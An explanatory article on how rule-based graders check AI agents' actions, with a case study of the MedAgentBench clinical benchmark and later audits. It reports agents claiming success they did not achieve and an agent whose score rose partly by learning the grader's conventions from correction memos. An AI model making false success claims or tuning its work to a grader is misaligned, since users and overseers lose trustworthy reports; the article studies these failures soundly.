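# Grading AI agents that take actions: rule-based graders and reference solutions

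## How an agent's actions can be graded

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools or other programs, reads the results and chooses its next call. Companies use agents to serve customers, book travel and edit records. Researchers compare them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic grading. When a task asks only for an answer, grading can be as simple as comparing text with a key. But much of an agent's work happens outside the text it writes. Cancelling a booking, for example, requires changing a database, and an agent can say it cancelled the booking without having made that change.

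The grader is the code that marks a finished run as passed or failed. Some papers call it a verifier or an evaluator. Leaderboards report its grades, and developers also use them as the reward when they train agents by trial and error. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) points out that both uses depend on grades that people can trust. A rule-based grader judges the result with fixed checks in code, not with a language model.

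In an invented example, a customer of an online shop has returned order 1042. The agent is told to refund the 30 dollars to the original card and then state the amount. Under the shop's rules, it must look up the order and confirm that the goods have arrived before it pays anything.

### Requests, effects and reports

The harness is the program around the model. It gives the agent its task, parses and runs its tool calls, and stops the run. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. After each request, the harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model returns a final message. Benchmarks usually add a round limit, the maximum number of turns an agent may take before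 the harness stops the run. They also need a rule for invalid actions, which are outputs the harness cannot parse or does not allow, such as a call to a tool that does not exist.

Many tools work through an API (application programming interface), a set of requests by which one program reads or changes data that another program holds. On the web these requests follow the HTTP standard, and each one names a method. Mozilla's *HTTP request methods*, a reference page for web developers, defines GET as a request that should only retrieve data, and POST as one that submits data, often changing something on the server. A correct run of the refund task might go like this:

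1. The agent sends `GET /orders/1042` and learns that the order cost 30 dollars, that the customer paid by card and that the goods are back in the warehouse.
2. It sends `POST /refunds` with the payload below. A payload is the structured data that a write request carries, usually in the JSON format.
3. The server creates a refund record and replies with its number.
4. The agent ends the run with the message "I have refunded 30 dollars to your card."

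```json
{
  "order_id": 1042,
  "amount": 30.00,
  "currency": "USD",
  "destination": "original_card"
}
```

The POST is a write action, a call meant to create, change or delete a record. The definition depends on the call's purpose because the HTTP method alone is an unreliable guide. According to Bolin, for example, Codex uses POST to send its prompt to the model, and no customer's record changes. A task that needs only an answer ("What did order 1042 cost?") is a query task. The refund is an action task, one that may require a write action.

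An agent's request, the effect of that request and the agent's report of it are separate facts, and they don't always match. A server can refuse a well-formed request, and an agent can report a refund that it never requested. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction using a flight booking as an example. The agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

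Such mismatches are common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 graded runs of customer-service agents. In 45 percent of the failed airline runs and 47 percent of the failed retail runs, the agent ended by claiming success when the records did not support it. The share was 3 percent in a telecom domain, where the simulated customer could also check the system. Advani classified the closing messages by matching phrases, and a hand check of 200 messages agreed with 91.5 percent of the classifications.

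### What a grader can inspect

A grader can inspect the requests the agent sent, the end state, the sequence of steps and the final answer. Each of these checks, used alone, would pass at least one run in which the agent handled a refund incorrectly.

A grader that checks requests searches the log for a POST to `/refunds` and compares each field of the payload with its expected value. It catches an agent that wrongly refunds 300 dollars or picks store credit. But suppose the agent sends a correct payload, the payment service returns an error, and the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way. The run passes because every field matches, even though the customer never gets the refund. Logging the server's response with each request helps the grader catch this kind of failure. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li et al., 2026) grades from a server-side log of this kind, partly so that agents earn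 no credit for actions they described but did not perform.

The end state is the contents of the environment's records when the run stops. Here the grader checks for one new refund of 30 dollars against order 1042, to the original card, so the run with the payment error now fails. The grader doesn't check how the agent reached the refund. If the goods have arrived, an agent that issues the refund without checking for them leaves the same database as one that checks first.

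Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call such runs corrupt successes. Across three models doing customer-service tasks, they found violations of this or a related kind in 27 to 78 percent of the runs that the benchmark passed. A language model made most of those judgments, so the range includes its mistakes. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) likewise found at least one broken procedure in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect outcome score. Not all of these violations would matter to a shop. For example, a frequent one was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message.

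An end-state check also detects errors only in the records it compares. If the grader reads only the entry for order 1042, an agent that refunds order 1043 as well will pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends checking records that the task should leave unchanged.

A grader can compare the agent's sequence of steps with an expected one, such as looking up the order, confirming the return, sending the refund, and answering the customer. This catches an agent that sends the refund before checking the order. But if the grader compares only tool names, it will pass an agent that takes every step in order but enters order number 1024 instead of 1042 in the refund. Sequence checks also tend to reject good work. Anthropic found them too rigid because agents regularly reach the goal by valid routes that the designers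 had not foreseen. For example, an agent might list all of the customer's orders in one call, find order 1042 and its return status there, and never use the expected lookup tool.

A grader can also check the agent's final message. If it only searches the message for "30", it passes an agent that wrote "I have refunded 30 dollars" without sending any request. The check is still needed, though, because the task asks the agent to state the amount. An agent that refunds correctly but tells the customer "13 dollars" has got part of the task wrong, and no database record shows the error.

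Designers combine checks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) requires both a correct final database and the necessary information in the agent's messages. The paper says that a pass may still be "necessary but not sufficient", since the agent could have skipped a confirmation that the policy requires. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects the agent's steps, the services' own logs and a snapshot of the end state as separate evidence.

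### Reference solutions

A grader also needs a reference solution to compare the run with. This can be a stored answer, a program that computes the answer, or a list of correct actions. Anthropic uses "reference solution" more narrowly, for a known working output that passes all the graders and so proves that the task is solvable.

A stored answer is a value or a set of records that the task's author fixed in advance, such as the text "30" or a copy of the refunds table with the expected row in it. Anyone can read it and see which result the grader accepts. It goes out of date if someone changes the price in the order data.

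A program can compute the answer from the records at grading time. For the refund, it could read the total of order 1042 and require a refund of that amount. This method still works when the data changes, but a bug in the program can misgrade every task that relies on it.

In this case, a list of correct actions contains one POST request and its payload. The grader can match the agent's calls against the list, or run the listed actions on a fresh copy of the database and compare the resulting state with the one the agent left. Such lists often leave out reads. *Gaia2* (2026), for example, lets agents read as much as they like and matches only their write actions.

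Stored answers become hard to write when several actions are acceptable. Suppose order 1042 held two items, at 18 and 12 dollars, and the shop's API accepts either one refund for the whole order or one for each item. Both routes return 30 dollars to the card, but the first leaves one refund record and the second leaves two, so a stored table with a single row would reject a run that correctly refunded the items separately. The author has to foresee and store every acceptable table, and three independent choices with two acceptable options each already give eight end states. The author must also exempt from the comparison any fields that the server fills in, such as the refund number and the time.

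A program can test whether the refunds for order 1042 add up to 30 dollars and all went to the original card. This test covers both routes, but its code is harder to write. Li and colleagues argue that a correct grader of end states requires understanding everything that actions can do in the environment.

Another option is to change the task. Yao and colleagues word each instruction so that only one final database state is possible, and they revise the wording after trial runs until they see no ambiguity. Zhu and colleagues instead recommend that the reference include every state that a successful run can reach. Precise instructions make grading simpler, but real customers are seldom so exact. A reference meant to cover every successful outcome may still omit some that its author didn't foresee.

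### Wrong verdicts and success rates

A false pass is a wrong run that the grader accepts, and a false fail is a correct run that it rejects. The grader that checks requests gave a false pass when it accepted the refund that the payment service refused. The grader that uses the stored table gave a false fail when it rejected the refund made in two parts. Searching for "30" also produces a false fail when a correct run ends with "thirty dollars".

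An overly strict grader can distort a result badly. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, where the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After researchers fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness, it scored 95 percent.

One easy way to find false passes is to run a do-nothing agent, which finishes at once without calling a tool. It fails the refund task as it stands. But if the return period for order 1042 had expired, the correct action would be to refuse the refund and leave the database unchanged. The do-nothing agent would match that end state without having read or said anything.

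The success rate is the share of runs that the grader passes, so it reflects both the agent's skill and the grader's errors. The contribution of each can be calculated if the grader's rates of false passes and false failures are known. Papers often report the success rate as pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed, averaged over tasks. For work that must go right every time, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that k separate attempts at a task all succeed. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds in 75 percent of attempts at a task has a pass^3 of 0.75³, about 42 percent, and a pass@3 of about 98 percent.

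In practice nobody knows the true rate, and researchers estimate it from repeated runs. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With six successes in eight refund runs and k = 3, there are 56 groups of three, and 20 of them are all successes, which gives 36 percent. Cubing 6/8 would give 42 percent, a shortcut that on average comes out too high. The benchmark's figure is the mean of these estimates over its tasks.

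Two agents with the same pass@1 can have very different pass^3 scores. An agent that always passes the same three quarters of the tasks, and only those, has a pass^3 of 75 percent, while an agent that has a 75 percent chance of passing each task on every attempt has a pass^3 of about 42 percent.

### Fixed rules or a language-model judge

The alternative to a rule-based grader is a second language model that judges the run. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* describes a range of such judges, from a model that reads the record of the run to one that is itself an agent.

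Fixed rules have practical advantages over the other grading methods. They give the same verdict every time they run on the same evidence, and they take very little compute. A failed check also shows which field was wrong, so a developer who disputes the grade can trace it to a line of code.

Fixed checks can also be more accurate than a model judge when the records show whether the task was done. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people judge 120 agent runs on desktop software. Fixed checks agreed with the human verdict on 113 runs, and a model judge agreed on 95. The checks had already been through a round of automated repair. Before that, they agreed with people 85.2 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the judge, so a good part of their lead came from the repair.

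Ye and colleagues gave a model judge the full transcript and the grader's source code, and it still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that their pipeline had caught with fixed rules. Adding the service logs did not help. The comparison doesn't cover violations that the pipeline missed. Advani found that confident closing messages mislead judges. On the customer-service runs, no judge scored above 0.65 at separating false claims from real successes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

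Rule-based graders can fail correct solutions that their designers did not foresee. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the reference solution, but the grader failed it. Some criteria also cannot be written as code. Wei and colleagues set aside 17 tasks that fixed checks could not fully verify, and they illustrate the difficulty with the example of checking whether an arrow in a diagram visibly joins the right two boxes. Mixed graders are a common compromise, with exact rules for identifiers and amounts and a model for free text. In the refund task, rules can check the order number, the amount and the card, while a model or a person judges whether the agent explained the refund clearly.

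## MedAgentBench: checking medical orders without carrying them out

MedAgentBench, published by Stanford University researchers in 2025, tests whether an agent can find information in a hospital's electronic health records and place orders there, such as a prescription or a blood test. Its graders check the orders that an agent tries to send, but the harness never passes those orders on to the record system. A finished run therefore contains the agent's requests and its report, but no resulting change in the records to compare them with.

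### Tasks, records and permitted outputs

Physicians wrote the benchmark's 300 tasks, which form ten categories of 30. Five categories contain query tasks, such as finding a patient's record number from a name and date of birth, calculating an age, or averaging blood glucose readings. The other five contain action tasks, which *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes. In one category the agent must record a measurement, and in another it must request a referral. The remaining three are conditional. The agent must order magnesium if the last magnesium level is recent and low, order potassium and a follow-up test if the last potassium level is low, or repeat a test of long-term blood sugar (HbA1C) if the last result is more than a year old.

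The tasks concern about 100 real patients. The designers removed the patients' identities and shifted the dates in their records. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, reports 785,207 records. Bellibatlu and colleagues found 695 patients on the server, but the tasks name only 98, so most are background that a search has to exclude.

The server follows FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard for exchanging health data. FHIR divides a record into typed units called resources. A blood pressure reading or a laboratory result is an Observation, an order for a drug is a MedicationRequest, and an order for a test or a referral is a ServiceRequest. The standard defines the same HTTP interactions for every type, so an agent that can search for one type can search for the others in much the same way.

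The agent has nine functions for working with these resources. Six search for patients, laboratory results, vital signs, diagnoses, procedures and medication orders, and the other three create vital-sign readings, medication orders and service requests. In the original design, the agent writes each request as text. In each round, it can send a GET request, send a POST request with a JSON payload, or finish with a list of answers. It has up to eight rounds, but a malformed output can end the run earlier.

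### How the grader reaches a verdict

The grader works from the transcript after the run ends. For a query task, the reference solution is a program that sends its own GET requests to the server and computes the answer from the patient's records. The grader then compares that answer with the list the agent returned.

This comparison depends on an answer's format as well as its value. In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues gave the agent new tools and a new prompt for the same tasks, and they had to teach it to return the number 10 rather than the text "10". They report that the original evaluation also failed correct answers because of their structure. On one of their own additional tasks, the agent returned a single −1 to show that a patient had no heart-rate readings. The evaluator marked the run wrong because it required a −1 for each of two time periods.

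A program that computes the reference answer can also have access to more data than the agent had. To save tokens, Chen and colleagues limited the agent's searches to 200 records, while the evaluation functions could request up to 5,000. For a patient with a long history, the reference answer could therefore depend on readings that were missing from the agent's search results.

For an action task, the grader needs four steps:

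1. It collects every POST request in the transcript.
2. It works out from the patient's records whether an order was due.
3. If one was due, it compares the request and its payload with hand-written conditions for that category. If none was due, it requires that the agent sent no POST.
4. If the task also asked for a value, it compares the agent's answer with the reference.

According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, the verdict in three of the five action categories depends only on the agent's requests, so step 4 does not affect it.

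### Orders that stop at the harness

The designers kept writes from reaching the server because it takes around 90 seconds to start. If an order changed the records, the server would need to restart with a fresh copy before the next task. Restarting before each of the 300 tasks would add seven and a half hours to each model's evaluation, unless several servers ran in parallel, and the designers tested 12 models.

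MedAgentBench's harness forwards only GET requests. When the agent sends a POST, the harness tries to load the payload as JSON. If the payload loads, the harness discards it and returns a message that the request succeeded.

The main benefit is that nobody has to reset the records. A wrong order for one patient can't affect a later task, the tasks can run in any sequence, and every model sees identical records. Bellibatlu and colleagues checked the server after 1,000 runs of their own and found that it held no ServiceRequest, although their agents had sent 189 ServiceRequest payloads.

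The agent also gets no feedback from a real record system. According to the NHS's *Create Interaction* page for developers connecting to England's health service, a working server that receives a POST validates the resource, assigns it an identifier and returns the status "201 Created" with the new resource's location. MedAgentBench's harness checks only that the payload is readable JSON. A payload with a missing patient, an impossible date or an invented field would get the same success message as a correct one.

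Bellibatlu and colleagues showed that the difference matters in practice by manually sending the same ServiceRequest payload to two addresses on the server. The server created the order at the address for service requests but rejected the payload at its root address with a 400 error. Their agents used both addresses, and the harness reported success either way. In one of the four configurations they tested, a small Llama model with random sampling, the agent sent orders to different addresses in different runs on 12 of the 43 tasks where it produced any order.

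This seems to have harmed the agents more than it corrupted the grades. None of the 251 passing runs in the study had sent an order to an address that the server would refuse. But in a hospital, an agent that made this mistake would see the error and could correct the address in the next round. In MedAgentBench, the agent is told that the order succeeded, so it finishes and fails the task. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks return such refusals, and point out that a refused order leaves nothing to reset. They also deleted the order that the server accepted, which suggests that cleaning up after a write doesn't always require a restart.

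Not carrying out orders can also mislead a careful agent. The nine functions include a search for medication orders, so an agent can prescribe a drug and then look up the prescription, but it will find nothing. It may reasonably conclude that the order was lost and send it again, and a grader that expects one order would then count a duplicate that the harness caused. For the same reason, the benchmark can't include a task in which the agent must change or cancel an order it placed earlier in the run.

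### A potassium level of 3.1

The potassium tasks show what a payload check involves. The instruction asks the agent to look up a patient's most recent potassium level and, if it is low, to order replacement potassium. It also tells the agent to pair the order with a blood test at 8 am the next day. The accompanying notes define a low level as one below 3.5 milliequivalents per litre (mEq/L), and they prescribe 10 mEq of oral potassium for every 0.1 by which the level falls short:

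$$\text{dose} = \frac{3.5 - \text{level}}{0.1} \times 10\ \text{mEq}$$

For a level of 3.1 the shortfall is 0.4, or four steps of 0.1, so the dose is 40 mEq.

This rule is part of the benchmark and is not medical advice. The preprint *Don’t stop the heart* criticises MedAgentBench for testing potassium dosing with a single rule, because small dosing errors can cause fatal heart rhythms and real cases are more complicated. A panel of clinicians wrote a fuller guideline and 20 cases for that study. Another 54 clinicians reviewed the cases and agreed at least somewhat with the recommended treatment in only 66.8 percent of those they evaluated. A grader for realistic potassium orders would therefore need an answer key that many doctors would dispute. The single rule avoids this problem by setting exactly one correct dose for each potassium level.

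A correct run takes four of the eight rounds. The agent sends a GET for the potassium results and reads 3.1, sends a POST to order the drug, sends another to order the repeat test, and finishes with the value 3.1. The payload for the drug order might look like the simplified example below, which uses an invented patient number. A complete payload would also identify the system that the drug code comes from.

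```json
{
  "resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
  "status": "active",
  "intent": "order",
  "subject": {"reference": "Patient/S0000001"},
  "medicationCodeableConcept": {
    "coding": [{"code": "40032-917-01"}]
  },
  "dosageInstruction": [{
    "route": "oral",
    "doseAndRate": [{
      "doseQuantity": {"value": 40, "unit": "mEq"}
    }]
  }]
}
```

The second payload, also simplified, orders the repeat test. The tasks are set on a fixed date, 13 November 2023, so "the next day at 8 am" refers to a single time.

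```json
{
  "resourceType": "ServiceRequest",
  "status": "active",
  "intent": "order",
  "subject": {"reference": "Patient/S0000001"},
  "code": {"coding": [{"code": "2823-3"}]},
  "occurrenceDateTime": "2023-11-14T08:00:00+00:00"
}
```

A grader for this case needs roughly the following checks. Chen and colleagues say they verify resource type, intent, status and patient, among other fields, in their own additional tasks.

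| Check | Expected here | An error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Number of POSTs | Two | No repeat test, or the same drug ordered twice |
| Address and resource type | One MedicationRequest, one ServiceRequest, each at its own address | An order sent to the server's root address |
| Patient | S0000001 in both | An order for somebody else |
| Status and intent | Active, order | A draft or a proposal |
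| Drug code | 40032-917-01 | A different drug |
| Dose and unit | 40 mEq | 4 mEq, 400 mEq or 40 mg |
| Route | Oral | An infusion |
| Test code | 2823-3 | A different blood test |
| Time of test | 8 am on 14 November | A test on the same day |

Each check can also be too strict. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the dosing formula gives slightly less than 40 for a level of 3.1, because computers can't store 3.1 exactly. A grader that required strict equality with its own calculation would reject the correct dose, so it needs a small tolerance. It should also accept the two orders in either sequence, since the instruction doesn't set one. A less obvious problem is that the published grader accepts the route only as a bare word such as "oral", a convention the task never mentions. Later audits found several faults, including this one.

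The fixed number of requests also excludes some reasonable work. Two orders of 20 mEq add up to the right amount, like the two-part refund in the shop example, but a grader that requires a single drug order would reject them.

### A potassium level of 4.1

The patient's potassium is 4.1, above the threshold of 3.5, so the correct run contains no write action. Chen and colleagues print their agent's reasoning for such a patient. The agent reads the value, notes that it exceeds the threshold, decides that the patient needs neither the drug nor the follow-up test, and gives 4.1 as its final answer. The grader mainly checks that the transcript contains no POST.

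Earlier versions of their agent had failed these tasks by withholding the potassium but still ordering the blood test for the next morning. The agent read "also pair this order with" a morning test as a separate instruction, and the grader failed it for the unwanted POST. Chen and colleagues call this a misreading but concede that a person could plausibly make the same one. If the instruction allows both readings, the verdict is arguably a false fail.

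Giving the agent a memory eliminated the error. After a failed task, a model wrote a short correction from the instruction, the agent's output and the expected response, and the harness added it to later prompts. The success rate rose from 91 to 98 percent on the 300 tasks and reached 100 percent on the potassium and HbA1C tasks. The prompt for writing these corrections included an instruction to think about what the evaluation function tests, so some of the improvement came from learning which interpretation of an ambiguous sentence this grader accepts.

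The no-action branch is also far more common. Ghafouri reports that only three of the original 300 tasks require a medication order. The magnesium and potassium categories together contain 60 tasks, so in at least 57 of them the right decision is to prescribe nothing.

### Which errors the payload checks catch

Ghafouri tested the original grader on 416 altered runs, each made by planting one known error in a correct run. The grader rejected 91 percent of them. It caught every order for the wrong patient, every dose ten times too large or too small, every swapped unit and every wrong code. Because it checks for the request itself, it also caught all 60 runs in which Ghafouri had deleted the required POST but the agent still reported the work as done, the kind of false success claim that Advani described.

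All of the misses were runs with the laboratory lookup removed. Ghafouri took the lookup out of 38 runs and left the order in place, and the grader accepted all 38. The grader checks whether the order is right for the patient, but not whether the agent had any grounds for it.

This gap matters less for the potassium dose than it may seem, since an agent that hasn't seen the value 3.1 is unlikely to order 40 mEq. It matters more when the value is 4.1, because an agent can skip the lookup, order nothing and be right. This happened rarely in unaltered runs with the two models Ghafouri tried. In nine of the 587 runs that the grader passed, the agent correctly placed no order but hadn't retrieved the result that would justify that decision.

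The test can reveal false passes but not false fails, because Ghafouri began with runs that the grader had already accepted. The original tasks also contain few medication orders, so Ghafouri added 15 magnesium and potassium tasks and used a script to write 32 of the 34 medication runs. The perfect record on doses therefore comes mostly from orders built from the benchmark's reference solutions, and real agents may format their orders in more varied ways.

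### The 2025 results and the choice of pass@1

The designers reported separate success rates for query and action tasks, and the two could differ widely. With 150 tasks of each kind, the percentages for two of the 12 models convert into these counts:

| Model | Query tasks | Action tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 85.33% (128) | 54.00% (81) | 69.67% (209) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.67% (79) | 71.33% (107) | 62.00% (186) |

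Claude had the highest overall score of any model tested, but Gemini passed 26 more of the action tasks. The overall ranking would have misled someone choosing a model to place orders.

Even the action rate mixes two abilities, because it counts both orders correctly placed and orders correctly withheld. Bellibatlu and colleagues report an extreme example in which a small Qwen model passed 46 percent of its runs on ten potassium tasks without ever ordering potassium. It passed only when the patient didn't need any.

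These scores are now out of date. Chen and colleagues reached their 91 percent with GPT-4.1, an older model, by improving its tools and instructions. In *World Feedback for Clinical Agents*, Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) measured 86.6 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original tasks they kept in a corrected set.

The designers scored a single attempt at each task (pass@1) because one incorrect action can have serious consequences in medicine. That is as good a reason to use pass^k, which requires every attempt to succeed, as it is to avoid pass@k. Bellibatlu and colleagues object that a single attempt can't show whether a wrong action would recur.

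Each agent attempted 50 action tasks five times with identical inputs. In the least stable configuration, the Llama model with random sampling, the orders differed between runs in all 43 tasks where it ordered anything. In one task it recorded the same blood pressure, 118 over 77, in three ways: as the text "118/77" under the code for the upper value, and as either 118 or 77 under the code for the lower value. In 22 of the 43 tasks, all five runs received the same verdict, nearly always a fail, so the score didn't reflect the variation. The study covers only two small models, and no task passed every time while the content of the order changed. It therefore shows that weak agents fail inconsistently, but leaves open whether strong agents' orders also vary when they succeed.

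### PhysicianBench: orders that change the record

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) carries out the agent's orders. Two of its authors, Kameron Black and Jonathan Chen, also worked on MedAgentBench, which the paper describes as assessing the intent of an action. PhysicianBench's 100 tasks come from real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. The agent has to investigate the patient, decide on treatment, place orders and write a plan, and the tasks require 27 tool calls on average.

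Each task has its own packaged copy of a FHIR server with one patient's record already loaded. The harness starts a fresh copy for the task and deletes it afterwards, so writes don't carry over to the next run. During the run they persist, and the agent can look up orders it has created. The tools for creating orders return the resource that the server created. If a call fails, the agent receives an error message and can try again.

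Liu and colleagues divide the tasks into 670 checkpoints, and a task passes only if all its checkpoints pass. The benchmark executes the agent's writes, so code can check the orders by querying the server after the run for resources the agent created. For a prescription, the code checks for a MedicationRequest with a matching drug name, a dose within an acceptable range and the right frequency. The range allows for more than one sound decision, unlike MedAgentBench's potassium formula. Grading is only partly rule-based, because other checkpoints use a language model to extract a value from the agent's text or to judge its reasoning against a rubric.

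In May 2026 the best model, GPT-5.5, passed 46.3 percent of the tasks on a single attempt and had a pass^3 of 28 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 came second, with 31.7 percent on a single attempt and a pass^3 of 18 percent. The tasks are much longer than MedAgentBench's, so we can't use the lower scores to judge the effect of executing writes.

An agent can recommend an action in its plan without ordering it, as one run by Claude Opus 4.6 shows. The patient was a 69-year-old woman with an adrenal disorder, unstable blood pressure and a racing heart. On the project's website, Liu and colleagues list six checkpoints for the task. Only one is graded purely by code, and it requires a ServiceRequest for a cardiology referral. The agent made 44 tool calls and saved a long management plan that mentioned the referral, but it never created the ServiceRequest. The run passed two of the six checkpoints. It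 also had more serious faults, including a wrong diagnosis and a recommendation for a drug that the patient should not have had.

Liu and colleagues describe the omission as an urgent referral that the agent named but did not order. However, the excerpt they print from the agent's plan advises referral if blood pressure remains poorly controlled after four to six weeks, and a doctor who meant to wait would not place the order that day. The agent fails the checkpoint on either reading, because the checkpoint requires the referral now. But if the agent meant to wait, it made a different clinical decision rather than forgetting to carry out its own. Across the benchmark, the main type of failure on checkpoints that test actions is a plan without a matching order.

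Catching this omission didn't require a working server. MedAgentBench's grader would also have detected the missing POST from the transcript, as it did in Ghafouri's 60 runs with a deleted order. Executing orders helps when the agent sends one that the record system refuses, like the refund that the payment service rejected.

A grader that searches for a required order can still miss an unwanted one, such as a second, harmful prescription. MedAgentBench's rule for the patient with a level of 4.1 is stricter because it allows no POST at all, even though the benchmark never carries out any orders.

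## What later audits of MedAgentBench found

MedAgentBench's grader requires the agent to send no order when none is due, so an agent that never orders anything can pass those tasks. Mantravadi and colleagues measured this effect with a do-nothing agent that returned an empty list of answers. It passed 250 of 600 tasks (41.7 percent).

The 600 tasks are the original 300 plus 300 that Chen and colleagues wrote for *MedAgentBench v2*. Chen's team was trying to build a better agent, and Mantravadi and colleagues wanted to train a small model by trial and error. Both teams repeatedly found verdicts that had little to do with the agent's skill.

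An agent that does nothing scores 41.7 percent on the whole set because many of the patients really do need no action. The problem is the proportion of such patients, not any single task. Chen and colleagues made 30 versions of each new task by inserting randomly chosen patients, so the share who need action depends on which patients are in the records. In four of the ten new task types, 70 to 97 percent of the patients need no action. The share is highest in the thyroid medication tasks, where only one patient in 30 needs any. A model that scored 50 percent on the whole set would be only about eight points ahead of an agent that did nothing.

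### Correct work that the graders reject

The graders for three task types require formats that the instructions don't mention. Two of them, for magnesium and potassium orders, accept the route only as a bare word. FHIR defines the route as a structured object that can hold a code, so an agent that follows the standard fails. The third grader, for average heart rates over the past six and the past twelve hours, rejects a single −1 in place of a pair.

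Another grader used the wrong date. One of the new task types asks the agent to order a follow-up CT scan if the last one is too old. The tasks are set in late 2023, but the grader calculated the scan's age from the current date on the computer running it. Suppose the limit is three months and the patient had a scan in September 2023. In November 2023 the scan is two months old, so the agent should order nothing, but a grader run in 2026 would calculate an age of more than two years and require a new scan. Mantravadi and colleagues found that this error reversed the correct decision in four of the 30 tasks when they were graded in 2025 or 2026. On those four, the grader fails an agent that correctly orders nothing and passes one that orders an unnecessary scan.

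The agent and the grader can also work from different data. Chen and colleagues suspect that their cap on the agent's search results caused some of the failures that look like poor reasoning. Mantravadi and colleagues found that when a search requested results sorted by date, the server returned fewer entries than the grader received. Sorting by date is the obvious way to find a patient's latest result. They avoided it in the program they wrote to produce correct runs, but an agent under test gets no indication that it should do the same.

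The last group of faults is ambiguous instructions. The potassium task doesn't make clear whether ordering the blood test depends on a low result. The HbA1C task is also ambiguous, and medical knowledge doesn't resolve the ambiguity. The agent must order a new test if the last result is more than a year old, but some patients have no result on file. An agent might order the test because a missing result is at least as bad as an old one, or order nothing because the condition isn't met. Chen and colleagues call both readings reasonable, and their agent switched between them, but the grader accepts only ordering the test.

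### What the agent learned from its corrections

Chen and colleagues raised the agent's score on the original tasks to 91.0 percent, and much of the gain came from ordinary engineering. They gave the agent a separate tool for each kind of search or order, so it no longer had to write raw HTTP requests, and a calculator for averages and doses.

But the prompt also gave the agent some of the grader's conventions. It included examples of good and bad final answers and forbade empty ones. It also said that when an instruction has the form "If X, then do Y, and also do Z", as the potassium instruction does, the agent should normally treat Z as depending on X too.

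Adding a memory of past corrections raised the score from 91 to 98.0 percent, a gain of 21 tasks. Chen and colleagues say they chose five failed tasks at random from each category for the corrections and held out the rest for testing. But only 27 tasks had failed at 91 percent, so most categories can't have supplied five. The final score also seems to include the tasks that the corrections came from, because the reported 96.67 percent on the four hardest categories is 116 out of 120, and those categories contain 120 tasks in total. If so, part of the gain came from repeating tasks for which the agent had already received the correct approach.

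The content of the corrections matters more, because the model that wrote them was given the evaluation's output. For the HbA1C task, it wrote that the agent should treat a missing result as more than a year old, answer −1 and order the test. This correction tells the agent which policy the grader accepts, but it doesn't make the agent a better clinician, because the opposite policy was just as defensible.

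Chen and colleagues attribute much of the improvement on the hard categories to the potassium and HbA1C tasks, the two they call ambiguous. Learning the grader's conventions therefore probably explains a large part of the seven points, though nobody has measured the share. Researchers could measure it by rewriting the two instructions so that each allows only one reading, then running the agent with and without its memory.

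Chen and colleagues interpret the results more hopefully. They think the agent had picked up the style in which these instructions are written, because after they added the HbA1C correction, it also stopped ordering needless blood tests in the potassium task, which had no correction of its own. That is possible, but the HbA1C correction was an instruction to order a test in a doubtful case, and on the potassium task the agent began to order fewer tests. An extra sentence about conditions may just have made the model follow all the conditions more carefully.

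Learning local conventions is useful in a hospital, and Chen and colleagues compare their agent to a new employee who improves with feedback. But its benchmark score of 98.0 percent isn't comparable with the scores of models that never saw the grader's output. The agent's 88.67 percent on the 300 new tasks is a better guide to its general skill. A co-author who hadn't seen those tasks in advance ran them without changing the agent's logic. Interpreting this score still requires comparing it with the do-nothing rate.

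Training can teach the same conventions. *Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical model that the company Actava AI trained on invented cases based on the model's earlier failures. After one round of training, its success rate on MedAgentBench rose from 84.7 to 94.3 percent. In one example, the untrained model requests an orthopaedic referral with the right code and gets only one field wrong, marking the request "routine". The grader requires "stat", meaning immediately, and the trained model writes "stat".

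### The repaired set and its scores

Mantravadi and colleagues built a corrected set, MedAgentBench-v3. They added the missing format rules to the instructions of three task types and fixed the CT grader's date at 13 November 2023. They also labelled every task by whether it required action, and removed enough no-action tasks that these never outnumbered the action tasks of the same type. This left 508 tasks, of which 463 require action and 45 do not. The do-nothing agent passes those 45, or 8.9 percent of the total.

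They then ran six models once on each task, using the original harness.

| Model | All tasks (508) | Action (463) | No action (45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.1% | 76.5% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.2% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 62.2% | 61.3% | 71.1% |
| Mistral Large | 50.4% | 49.0% | 64.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.6% | 23.8% | 66.7% |
| Do-nothing agent | 8.9% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

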